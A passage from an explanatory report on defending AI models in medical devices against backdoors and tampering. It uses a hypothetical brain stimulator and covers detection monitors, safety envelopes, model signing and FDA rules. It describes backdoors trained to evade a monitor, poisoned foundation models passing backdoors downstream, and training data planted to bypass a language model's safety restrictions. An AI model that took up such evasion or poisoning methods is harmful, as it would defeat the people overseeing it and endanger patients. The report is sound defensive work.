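| TeCo | Answers to degraded copies | 55.0%, 51.8% | 99.2%, 39.5% | 1.8 to 4.3 |
| Scale-Up | Answers to brightened copies | 85.0%, 42.0% | 91.8%, 65.0% | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| PatchProc | Answers to copies with altered patches | 87.6%, 21.4% | 87.0%, 26.8% | 0.7 to 0.8 |
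| DeDe | Internal features, through a trained decoder | 50.2%, 25.8% | 55.1%, 28.0% | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| BackdoorIDS | Internal features of masked copies | 5.0%, 10.8% | 93.2%, 16.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| DetectViT | Attention heads | 90.8%, 5.9% | 100%, 0.2% | 0.01 to 0.02 |

BackdoorIDS caught only 5% of the triggered images in the first attack because it examines features that the model computes before the tampered part. Even a good monitor can therefore miss an attack if it checks the wrong part of the model. The times were measured on a powerful desktop graphics card, and all the images were everyday ones, so a manufacturer cannot assume the same speeds or detection rates on a medical device.

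The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the clean pictures used to set the threshold. For the picture-and-text model, it was 0.17% with 128 wildlife photographs and 8.5% with 128 photographs of food. If clean scores followed a bell curve and the calibration pictures were typical, each score should exceed its threshold less than 0.15% of the time. A maker should calibrate on recordings from the patients and equipment the device will be used with, and measure the false-alarm rate on new recordings.

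Huang and colleagues also trained backdoors to avoid their monitor. Against LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, the adapted attack succeeded 35% of the time, down from 99%, but the monitor no longer caught any of it and the model's ordinary performance hardly changed. They concluded that an attacker cannot suppress the monitor's signals without destroying the attack, but this attack was only weakened. An attacker who wanted to harm some patients unnoticed might accept the lower success rate.

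Poor calibration can make a monitor useless. Boisvert and colleagues tested a monitor called Watch the Weights, which subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards to find the main directions of change. During use, it flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tool tasks and all harmless web tasks. In the tool tests, the calibration data were mostly general examples, so legitimate airline bookings looked abnormal. Similarly, a stimulator's monitor calibrated on recordings made at rest in a clinic could raise false alarms once the patient went home and started walking.

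### Monitors on models they have not seen

A maker might buy a monitor developed on someone else's model, or keep its own monitor after updating the decoder. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested how well such reuse works for language-model agents. The study used 1,198 logs from agents built on six commercial and open models. Half of the logs came from runs with simulated attacks. For each model, Sanna trained a detector on 51 features of the logs, such as how long each step took and how much data the agent read.

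| Training of the detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, tested on the same model | 92.7% |
| One model, tested on the other five | 49.2% |
| All six models together | 89.8% |
| All six, with the model's name as an extra feature | 90.6% |
| Majority vote of the six single-model detectors | 62.8% |

Half of the logs came from attacks, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detectors had learned patterns specific to one model, especially in timing, and some of those patterns may reflect the provider's hardware and network more than the model. Sanna recommends adding the model's name, but nearly all of the improvement came from training on all six models, and the name added less than one percentage point. Combining the detectors by vote worked poorly because most of them did about as well as chance.

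These attacks used malicious examples in the agent's instructions or altered software tools, and the study excluded tampered weights. Its results are still a warning for neural devices, where calibration gives each patient a slightly different decoder. A maker should test its monitor on decoders calibrated for people outside the monitor's training data, and repeat the test after every update.

### Comparison with other models

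If the model cannot serve as its own standard, another model might provide a standard for checking it. Abtahi and colleagues propose an approach for hospitals, called MEDLEY, in which several different models process the same case and staff investigate when the models' disagreements form a pattern. A radiology department, for example, would compare the current version of its software with the two previous versions and with other vendors' products.

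Staff could learn little from a single disagreement between models. Abtahi and colleagues write that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If models disagreed as often, a department that reads 200 scans a day would see 6 to 10 disagreements daily without any attack. MEDLEY would instead look for a sudden rise in disagreements or a cluster of them in one group of patients. Abtahi and colleagues label all of MEDLEY's configurations "unvalidated" and leave the computing cost, the number of alerts and the false-alarm rate for future research.

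Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs and data are unlikely to share a vulnerability. That is reasonable for models with separate origins, but different vendors can build products on the same foundation model. In the paper's supply-chain scenario, a poisoned foundation model passes its backdoor to every product built on it. If the backdoor survives each vendor's fine-tuning, two such products could give the same wrong answer.

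MEDLEY treats a change as probably legitimate if different models agree with one another but differ from their earlier versions. This rule would make the problem worse, because a tampered update to a shared foundation model would produce the same pattern. Before counting two models as independent checks, the hospital should ask each vendor which foundation model and datasets it used.

The stimulator could make a much simpler comparison by checking the decoder against a fixed rule, like those in approved adaptive stimulators. The rule could raise an alarm if beta activity stayed above a threshold for ten minutes while the decoder kept the current low. It has no learned weights and needs almost no computing power. It needs its own copy of the raw signal, because a tampered calibration factor that halved the recorded beta activity would otherwise give both the rule and the decoder the same false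 reading.

### Clinicians and patients as a check

Clinician review is the most natural check on diagnostic models, because a radiologist can look at the scan and disagree with the software. It works less well if the software also decides which scans the radiologist reads first, because a scan on which it missed pneumonia will then be read last. A clinical language model may also give a plausible medical reason for wrong advice, as happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

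None of the works cited here measures how often clinicians catch a tampered model's errors. Abtahi and colleagues make human override the primary defence for intensive-care triage in a crisis, but in their scenario that is when staff have the least time to question a recommendation.

A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch the software's errors by giving them archived cases with deliberately wrong answers. If they caught 45 of 60, their estimated detection rate would be 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The assurance case could use that figure, at least for errors like the ones the hospital planted.

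Nobody can review 86,400 stimulation decisions a day. The clinician sees a summary at the next appointment, and until then the patient is the only observer. Patients notice a sudden tremor or slurred speech but may mistake a slow decline for the disease getting worse. Patients' ratings and smartwatch measurements of tremor, like those in Gao and colleagues' trial, do not pass through the decoder, so they could reveal undertreatment that does not show in the decoder's records.

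### How many false alarms the stimulator can tolerate

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the stimulator's 86,400 daily decisions, the patient gets about 86 false alarms a day. For fewer than one a week, the rate has to be below

1 / (7 × 86,400) = 1 / 604,800

or about 1.7 in a million. The lowest false-alarm rate in the table of image monitors, 0.17%, would produce about 147 alarms a day. For a hospital that reads 200 scans a day, the same rate means one false alarm every three days, which a radiologist could easily handle.

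Real alarms would be hard to find among the false ones. If a natural trigger occurs in one second out of a million and the monitor always catches it, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Even in Sanna's example, where 1% of a company's 10,000 daily agent sessions are malicious, the detector would catch 93 attacks and wrongly flag about 703 harmless sessions, so only about 12% of its alarms would be real.

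To demonstrate such a low rate by the 3/n rule, the maker would need about 1.8 million independent seconds without a false alarm, which is 21 days of recording. In practice it would need considerably more, because neighbouring seconds are too alike to be independent.

The maker can make the problem easier by having the monitor judge longer periods. A wrong current for one second does little harm, so the monitor could add up its evidence and decide once an hour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping false alarms below one a week requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.6% per hour. However, an attack can then continue for up to an hour before the alarm.

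Alternatively, the implant could run a lightweight check and store the seconds it flags, and the patient's charger could run a more demanding check on them overnight. Reese and colleagues suggest a similar division between a lightweight filter and a more demanding method that runs offline. If the second check also wrongly flags 0.1% of the seconds it examines, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the 86 daily false alarms fall to about 0.6 a week. The two checks would probably share some mistakes, though, since the same burst of electrical interference could trigger a false alarm in both.

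### Limits that do not depend on detection

A safety envelope limits harm even when an attack goes undetected, because its limits apply to every decoder output, whatever the cause. The undetectability theorem is therefore no obstacle to it. This is a strong argument for building the envelope first and treating the monitor as an addition.

Suppose one patient does well on 2 mA. The clinician sets a floor of 1 mA, a ceiling of 3 mA and a maximum change of 0.1 mA per second, and a separate controller enforces all three limits. These figures are invented, and the table follows from them.

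| What the tampered decoder requests | What the patient receives | Effect of the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mA for one second | At most 2.1 mA | Prevents almost all of the harm |
| 5 mA for ten minutes | 3 mA, reached after ten seconds | Caps the excess at 1 mA |
| Swings between 0 and 5 mA every second | Between 1.9 and 2.1 mA | Removes the swings |
| Nothing for ten minutes | 1 mA, reached after ten seconds | Preserves half of the current |
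| 1.2 mA all day | 1.2 mA | None |

The envelope's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that the decoder can give too little treatment while staying within every limit. Without the floor, it could withhold treatment altogether. A higher floor would help, but a patient whose medication is working may need less current and could develop involuntary movements. The envelope's width therefore depends on how far the clinician trusts the decoder. Raising the floor and lowering the ceiling until both were 2 mA would prevent the decoder from doing harm, but would leave it nothing to adjust.

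The protection also depends on keeping the envelope separate from the model. If one update can change both the weights and the limits, an attacker who controls that update can loosen the limits while altering the model. The maker should store each patient's limits outside the model file, require a clinician's authorisation to change them, and run the limiting code where a compromised decoder cannot overwrite it.

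Diagnostic software can also have limits on its output. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of Dynasmile, which turns a video of a patient's smile into 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements. A program could reject a set of landmarks that no human face could have. This is their argument, not the result of a poisoning test, and the check would miss a wrong measurement that is anatomically possible.

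### Falling back to fixed stimulation

When something goes wrong, the stimulator can stop using the decoder and deliver a constant current that the clinician chose in advance. In the invented device, this would work as follows:

1. The controller that enforces the envelope receives the decoder's request every second, along with any alarm from the monitor.
2. If the alarm persists, the requests stop or the patient presses a button, the controller disconnects the decoder.
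3. It moves the current to the fixed value at the permitted rate. From 1 mA to 2 mA takes ten seconds.
4. It records the event, alerts the patient and clinic, and keeps the current fixed until a clinician reconnects the decoder.

Fixed stimulation is an unusually good fallback for a learned controller because it still treats the patient. In a small trial by Gao and colleagues, it worked about as well as the controller. Judging by the trial's energy savings, returning to continuous stimulation would use about 1.3 to 2.2 times as much energy as the controller, so the battery would run down faster.

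A mild fallback also makes false alarms less harmful. The maker could let the decoder reconnect automatically after a brief alarm and call in the clinician only if alarms recur. But at 86 alarms a day, each followed by ten minutes of fixed stimulation, the patient could spend up to 14 hours a day without adaptive treatment. An attacker who can set off the monitor with interference could cause the same loss.

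An undetected attack does not trigger the fallback, so the decoder that requests 1.2 mA all day would keep running. A clinic could look for such an attack by scheduling days of fixed stimulation and comparing the patient's tremor and own ratings with those on adaptive days. If the patient is clearly and repeatedly better on fixed stimulation, the clinic has a reason to distrust the decoder, whether the cause is tampering or poor design. The comparison needs enough days to average out changes in medication and sleep, and nobody appears to have tested it as a security check.

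Some devices have no fallback state that is safe in every situation. If a decoder controls a pneumatic glove, opening the hand could drop a hot drink, and keeping it closed could prevent the patient from letting go when they need to. The maker has to choose the fallback for each task, preferably with a manual release that works without the decoder.

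## Recording and verifying where a model came from

A safety envelope limits the harm a tampered decoder can do once it is running. To keep such a decoder out of the implant, the maker of the hypothetical stimulator has to record at every hand-over which file arrived, who released it and what they made it from.

### Hashing and signing a model file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and no practical computer can construct a second file with the same hash. But anyone can calculate a hash, so if a website displays the hash beside the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too.

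A signature solves this problem. Making one takes a private key that only the signer holds, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. One method, RSA, raises numbers to a power and keeps the remainder after division. In a toy version, the public key is 3, the private key is 7 and the divisor is 33. If the file's hash is 4, the signer computes

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

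and publishes 16 as the signature. The device maker checks it with the public key:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

This matches the hash. If somebody altered the file so that its hash became 5, the check would fail. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

A model usually consists of several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends listing the hash of every file in a manifest and signing the manifest. To verify the model, the device maker checks the signature, hashes its own copies of the files, and rejects the model if any hash differs from the one in the manifest.

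The manifest should cover every file in the release, not just the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata files, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking the signature at the time of use would have prevented the attack. In the stimulator, the settings file matters as much as the weights because it could contain a tampered calibration factor.

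The maker also has to know whose signature to expect, since a stranger's signature can also be valid. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, links signatures to a login account and records them in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. Someone who takes over the account can still sign files, but the owner can find the extra entry in the log.

### Suppliers, recordings and training code

The first control is the choice of supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) advises organisations that buy or build AI to identify every supplier and subcontractor, review their security practices and put security requirements into the contract. The stimulator's maker could require suppliers to sign their releases, keep training records for the life of the implant and report a break-in within a fixed number of days. The contract establishes who is responsible and what they promised, but it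 does not show that they did it. The Directorate says that using reputable sources reduces the risk of a tampered model but does not eliminate it.

The next record is a dataset manifest, which lists each recording's hash, participant code number, site and date, the origin of its labels, and the software that processed the signal. The maker can use the manifest to check that the recordings about to enter training are exactly those listed, and later to remove one hospital's data and retrain.

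The manifest cannot show that the recordings were sound when somebody listed them. The Directorate warns that checksums and signatures verify data only against its source and cannot detect changes made before publication. If a research coordinator adds a trigger to a recording on Tuesday and the hospital hashes its files on Friday, the poisoned recording gets a valid hash. If the recording equipment instead hashes and signs each file as the session ends, the coordinator has to interfere with the equipment or the session, which is harder to do unnoticed.

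Access control limits who can change the training code and the objective. With two-person review, no change takes effect until a second engineer approves it. The version history then proves that two accounts approved the change, but it doesn't prove that two people understood it. In the user study that Childress and colleagues cite, most of the professional reviewers missed a structural backdoor. The rule must also cover changes to its own settings, or an administrator could temporarily switch off the review.

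*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that developers of the most advanced general models use access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes, and judges such protection significantly underdeveloped even among those developers. A small device company has the further difficulty that it may employ only two people who can read the training code.

### A training run that leaves evidence

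For an isolated training run, the maker uses a freshly installed computer with no internet access and loads only the listed recordings, the approved code, fixed versions of the software packages and the starting weights. Without internet access, a tampered package can't fetch new instructions or send data out during training. But if an approved package already contains code that alters the loss, that code will still run.

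The run also needs a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. One method includes the previous hash in each new one:

hash of entry n = hash of (text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Anyone who edits entry 40 changes its hash and the hash of every later entry. An engineer with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the maker regularly sends the latest hash to a department that the engineer does not control.

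When training ends, the system issues an attestation, a signed statement about the model. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim: that the model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. A signer can make a false claim, so an attestation is only as trustworthy as its signer. If the engineer who trained the decoder signs it, the maker has to rely on that engineer's honesty. If a separate service controls the run and signs the statement, a dishonest engineer would have to break into that service to falsify it.

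### Signed weights and a list of parts

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the signer released, but not that the signer trained it honestly or knew what was in it. CoSAI mentions SolarWinds as a case of a leaked signing key, but the intruders altered the software before the company signed it, so customers received tampered updates with genuine signatures.

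Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the public model's signature no longer matches and the maker has to sign the fine-tuned model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that developers lack an efficient way to bind signed statements about training data to the resulting model. The maker can state that it trained decoder C from model A on recordings B, but to verify this, an assessor has to repeat the training run or find other proof.

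The bill of materials brings these records together. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements for AI systems. For a model, they include its producer, version, hash and the earlier model it came from. For a dataset, they include a hash and its provenance, down to how people collected and labelled the data. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners followed in July with a baseline for software in general, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). (Some regulators require device makers to supply a bill of materials.)

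Such a list is most useful when a supplier reports a security problem. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, a maker with complete bills of materials could have looked up which of its products contained a model from the site, and which version. But listing a component doesn't involve inspecting it, so a poisoned dataset can have a complete and accurate entry. The working group writes that a bill of materials is not sufficient and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those would help with a backdoor only after somebody had found and reported it.

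### From the converted file to the implant

The maker checks the decoder's signature before converting it. This proves that the right file went into the converter, but it doesn't verify the converted file, which has a different hash. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, identify conversion for small devices as a separate opportunity for attack.

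The best evidence on checking the compression step comes from language models. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format for compressed models that people run on their own computers. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression under known conditions and expect an identical file. This was partly inevitable, because the format has no field for the compiler and processor.

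Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight model files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model's description page, they matched one. After adding two missing details, the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on another type of processor.

The stimulator's maker can avoid that investigation by recording the converter's version, the compiler, every setting and any calibration data. It then runs the conversion on two separately managed computers, compares the hashes of the output files and signs the result. A match shows that the recorded process produces this file from this decoder. It would not expose a backdoor already in the decoder, or a tampered converter installed on both computers, because the two output files would still match.

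Checking at start-up, often called verified boot, extends the chain into the implant:

1. A small program in memory that nobody can rewrite holds the maker's public key and checks the main software.
2. The main software checks the weights and the settings file.
3. If a check fails, the implant loads the previous approved version or delivers fixed stimulation.

The third step matters because a patient with Parkinson's disease still needs treatment if the check fails, whereas an ordinary computer can refuse to start. Hashing the model should take little computation. Gao and colleagues' compressed controller needs about 400 multiplications per decision, which suggests roughly 400 weights, or 1.6 kilobytes at four bytes each. None of the works cited here tests a start-up check on an implant. An implant may also run for years without restarting, so the maker should repeat the check on a schedule.

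Start-up checks prove that the stored file is one the maker approved. They miss faults that occur during a calculation, like those Hommes and colleagues caused. They also fail if the clinic calibrates the decoder to each patient, because the adjusted weights no longer match the maker's signature. The maker could keep the common decoder fixed and store each patient's adjustments in a small second file, which the clinic signs with its own key.

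Bagley and colleagues recommend giving every device a unique digital credential at the factory so it can prove its identity to the equipment it connects to. This would expose a counterfeit implant swapped in at a warehouse, but the equipment could identify the weights in a genuine implant only if the implant also reported their hash.

The implant accepts only updates signed by the maker. An attacker could still send an old version with a known flaw, because its signature remains valid. Each update therefore also needs a version number. Rejecting all older versions would conflict with Schroder and colleagues' advice to allow a return to a stable one. The maker could instead sign a short list of the earlier versions it still considers safe.

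A thief with the signing key can bypass all of this, so the maker should keep the key in a hardware module that takes two people to operate, and use a separate key for the safety limits. Bagley and colleagues also stress cryptography that would withstand a future quantum computer. Long-lived implants should use it for signatures as well as encryption, because replacing the built-in public key could require surgery.

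### Two attacks on the stimulator's model

The table follows the model from the public recordings to the patient, assuming that the maker applies every control above.

| Hand-over | Check | Substituted file | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public recordings to the model's developer | Unknown to the maker | May pass | Passes |
| Repository to the maker | Developer's signature | Caught | Passes, inside the weights |
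| Trial hospital to the maker | Signed dataset manifest | Caught if swapped after hashing | Passes if added before hashing |
| Training computer to storage | Signed training record | Caught | Passes |
| Storage to the converter and its output | Signature check, then repeated conversion | Caught | Passes |
| Update server to the tablet and implant | Signature and version check in the implant | Caught | Passes |
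| Calibration in the clinic | Clinic's signature on the adjustments | Caught if swapped after signing | Passes if the calibration recordings are poisoned |

If an intruder at the repository replaces the public model, its hash no longer matches the developer's signed manifest, and the device maker rejects the download. But if the developer never signed the model and the maker copies the hash from the same web page as the model, the substitution succeeds. The maker then signs a decoder built on the wrong model, and the decoder passes every later check.

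If a coordinator at a trial hospital adds a trigger to the recordings of 100 trials before anyone hashes them, the manifest, the training record and the update will all carry valid signatures, and the implant will load a backdoored decoder. To stop this, the maker has to find the poisoning by reviewing the recordings or testing the decoder.

The records still help afterwards. If the hospital later reports the coordinator, the maker can list the decoder versions that were trained on those recordings and the patients whose implants run them, then retrain without that site's data. Without the records, it would have to treat all 2,000 implants as suspect.

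### Signing, attestation and bills of materials in 2026

The tools for signing models are ready to use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The software accepts any model format and works with Sigstore or an organisation's own keys. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA says it has signed every one of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated signing into Google's Kaggle through a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

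Fewer organisations seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, found in July that enforcing a signature check at download was still a manual task. A device maker that downloads a signed model without verifying the signature gets no protection from it.

Build attestation is less advanced. In September 2025, CoSAI described signed provenance statements as a feature planned for later releases of the OpenSSF software. Research systems already produce them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes one that generates a bill of materials during training, but says that most mainstream training platforms are designed more for ease of use than for verifiability.

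The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. *AIBoMGen* describes their adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness and immature tools. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated a bill for each of 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*). The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, including 20 points from a category that every bill filled completely. Only 38,542 bills, about 39%, named any dataset. A name is also much weaker evidence than a hash, since the contents of a public dataset can change.

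These figures measure what model publishers document, and the researchers made the bills of materials themselves. None of the works cited gives the share of public models that carry a signature, the share of developers who publish a bill of materials, or any figure for medical device makers. An assessor should ask the supplier directly and have a signature verified on the spot.

### Repeating the training or proving how it happened

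Repeating a whole training run to compare the weights is cheap for a small decoder but not for a foundation model. For a large language model, a common rule of thumb puts the work at six calculations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens would then need

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ calculations

That comes to about 580,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1.2 million, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour. The larger obstacle for a device maker is that the supplier would have to hand over its training data.

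Exact results are also hard to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated the statistics that guide one model's compression, using the same text and software release as the publisher. None of the 186 sets of values matched the publisher's exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Compressing the model with the recalculated statistics changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. Training involves far more arithmetic, so identical weights are even harder to reproduce.

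Liu and Tsai also measured how much tampering can go undetected in a near match. In their compression tests, randomly placed changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for ordinary differences between computers, and their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted change.

Repeating randomly chosen training steps takes less computation than repeating the whole training run. If 100 of 100,000 steps were tampered with, checking about 3,000 gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one step was tampered with, an assessor would have to check 95,000 for the same chance. The supplier also has to store the weights around any step an assessor might choose, and each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

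Specialised hardware can also help verify where a model came from. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems based on this idea, including AICert, which links the training configuration and dataset hashes to the finished model. The assessor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area instead of the engineer.

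In principle, a supplier could instead give a cryptographic proof that it followed a stated training procedure, without revealing the data. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. None of the works cited here measures how much computation either method needs for a medical model. Neither method would reveal poisoned data, because a supplier that follows the stated procedure on poisoned recordings can still produce a valid proof.

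### When the supplier discloses little

Many device makers will depend on a foundation model whose supplier doesn't disclose the training data, the code or the names of its contractors. Banerjee and Aarne report a case that shows the risk. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the developer of the language model DeepSeek R1 used for training. The text later let users bypass the model's safety restrictions, even though a signature on the model would have been valid.

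If the device maker can download the weights, it can at least make sure that the version it uses doesn't change. It should record the file's hash, keep its own copy, and confirm the hash with the supplier through a channel other than the download page. Every later test then applies to a known file. Confirming the hash matters most if the maker first downloaded the model from Hugging Face after the break-in.

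If the supplier offers the model only as an online service, the maker has no file to hash. In that case, the G7 guidance calls for marking the hash as unknown in the bill of materials. The contract should name a fixed version and require notice before any change. The maker can also send the same few hundred test questions every day, with the model's random variation switched off where the service allows it. A sudden shift in the answers suggests the supplier changed something, but this test would miss a backdoor whose trigger is not among the questions.

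The maker can ask for narrower disclosures that a secretive supplier might accept. An independent auditor could inspect the data and training records under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement of what they checked. The supplier could also sign specific claims, for example that it trained on no user feedback after a given date. From these signatures, the maker would know whom to hold responsible if a claim proved false, but could not be sure that the claim was true.

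If the supplier refuses all of this, the maker should record the training data as unknown and treat the model as untrusted. For the stimulator, the maker could train a decoder on its own recordings alone and compare it with the one built on the foundation model. If the foundation model raised accuracy only from 84% to 85%, that would hardly justify putting weights of unknown origin into 2,000 patients. A large gain in symptom control might justify it, provided that the safety envelope holds regardless of what the decoder requests.

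## What regulators and standards require

The maker of the hypothetical stimulator now has test results for its decoder and records of where the decoder came from. It must show a regulator as much of this as a statute or regulation requires. Guidance describes what the regulator would like to see, but the maker may satisfy the law in another way. A standard is voluntary unless a law adopts it.

In the United States, the binding rules do not mention poisoned training data, but the FDA discusses it in a draft that device makers do not yet have to follow.

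### Binding law in the United States

The main statute is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. It took effect on March 29, 2023 and applies to "cyber devices". A cyber device can connect to the internet, has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, and includes software that the sponsor (the company applying to sell the device) has validated, installed or authorised.

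FDA interprets the second condition broadly. A device meets it by having a USB port, a Bluetooth radio, or a magnetic link through which a clinician programs an implant, even if the sponsor never meant the device to go online. The stimulator takes its updates from a clinic tablet, so it is almost certainly a cyber device.

The sponsor of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
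- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and issue patches
- provide a bill of materials for the software, including commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components
- meet any further security requirements that FDA sets by regulation

Failing to meet the second duty is a prohibited act under federal law. None of the four duties mentions training data, models or weights. All four fall on the sponsor, so a company that only supplies the sponsor with a foundation model has no duty under this section.

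Section 524B also does not cover applications to start a clinical trial, which matters for implanted brain-computer interfaces because most of them are still in trials. FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023) pointed this out soon after the law took effect and asked FDA to clarify what it expected. In its 2026 guidance, FDA recommends a shorter set of documents for trials, including a bill of materials, diagrams of the system and its update path, and a patient consent form that describes the cybersecurity risks. FDA does not specifically recommend submitting the threat model or security test results at this stage, though it says they could be helpful.

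The other binding text is the Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2, 2026. It requires US makers to follow the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, a previously voluntary international standard for how device companies run their design and production. The maker must manage risk, validate its design and have controls to ensure that suppliers meet its requirements.

These duties don't mention AI models specifically, but they apply to a purchased one. The supplier controls are only as strong as the requirements the device maker writes. If the stimulator's maker never asked the model's developer for training records or a signature, the developer meets every requirement by delivering a working file.

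### FDA's cybersecurity guidance

FDA revised its June 2025 premarket cybersecurity guidance in February 2026, mainly to align it with the new quality regulation. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that FDA used a procedure for minor changes and clarifications. The revised guidance mentions AI once, to confirm that the security objectives cover devices containing AI, and does not mention data poisoning.

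Several of FDA's general recommendations still apply to a tampered model. FDA asks for a threat model that covers risks from the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment and updates. It also asks for a security assessment of all third-party software and a plan for replacing a component if its supplier stops supporting it. If a supplier will not share source code, FDA suggests that an independent third party could hold a copy. A device maker could arrange the same for a foundation model's weights and training records.

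The bill of materials is less helpful because FDA does not ask for it to list models or datasets. For each software component, FDA asks for a basic set of details that a US government-led group defined in October 2021, plus the level of support and the date support ends. The G7 working group's list of minimum elements includes models and datasets, but it is voluntary and came out three months after FDA's guidance.

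FDA's wording arguably already covers weights. FDA explains what counts as software by quoting a National Institute of Standards and Technology definition that includes "data stored in hardware", which describes the weights in an implant. FDA has not drawn this conclusion in the guidance, and the definition would not cover training data, which never enters the device. The stimulator's maker should list its models and datasets anyway, since nothing in the guidance prevents it.

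Other recommendations start too late in the supply chain. FDA asks the maker to describe how an attack could harm many patients at once, which is the main danger of a poisoned decoder, but it bases this request on the device's ability to connect to other products or networks. The same poisoned decoder would be in all 2,000 stimulators even if none of them could connect to anything. FDA's example of a complete update path runs from the maker's update server to the clinic equipment that programs a cardiac implant. It omits the training computer, where someone could have altered the model before it reached the server.

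FDA warns that cryptographic checks can confirm that data has not changed but not that it is valid, and it recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe limits. This recommendation supports using a safety envelope for a stimulator. FDA also advises against letting a device return to older software unless safety requires it, and suggests specially signed permission for those cases. The signed list of safe earlier versions described for the stimulator would fit that advice.

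### New weights after approval

A retrained decoder could receive less security review than the original. When a maker applies for permission to change a cyber device, FDA distinguishes changes that may affect cybersecurity, such as new encryption or a new update mechanism, from changes that probably do not. FDA's examples of the latter include "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity".

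Retraining a network of the same design seems to fit this description, because only the weights change. The maker would submit a bill of materials, an update to its earlier vulnerability plan, and a statement about critical vulnerabilities and any it had fixed, instead of repeating the full security documentation. Yet replacing the weights is one of the most direct ways to tamper with a model. FDA says it will still take known security concerns into account. "Algorithm" may also have a narrower meaning than this reading assumes, so a maker should ask FDA before relying on the shorter list.

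Under section 515C of the same Act, a maker can ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, and changes made according to that plan need no new application. In its August 2025 guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain and evaluate the model, and deliver the update.

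Section 524B requires a security filing with an application, so a retrained model that stays within the authorised plan can reach patients without a new security filing. The maker's continuing duties still apply, but FDA may not see the new training data before the update goes out. The plan is therefore the best place for the maker to commit to checks on each new version. For the stimulator, the plan could require a comparison with the previous weights, a signed dataset manifest and a repeat of the planted-backdoor test, and forbid release if any of these failed.

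### Where FDA names data poisoning

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that directly addresses these attacks. It defines data poisoning as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data. It also warns that attackers could embed backdoors during training, or use skewed fine-tuning data to amplify existing biases in a pre-trained model. Every page is marked "Not for Implementation". FDA lists finalizing the draft among its priorities for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

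Under the draft, a maker would give the reviewer the clinical sites and dates for its training data, describe the dataset's limitations, and explain who annotated the data and how disagreements were resolved. FDA recommends that annotators work without seeing one another's decisions. The maker would also describe version control for the datasets and any difference between the model it tested and the one it released, which could reveal a conversion step.

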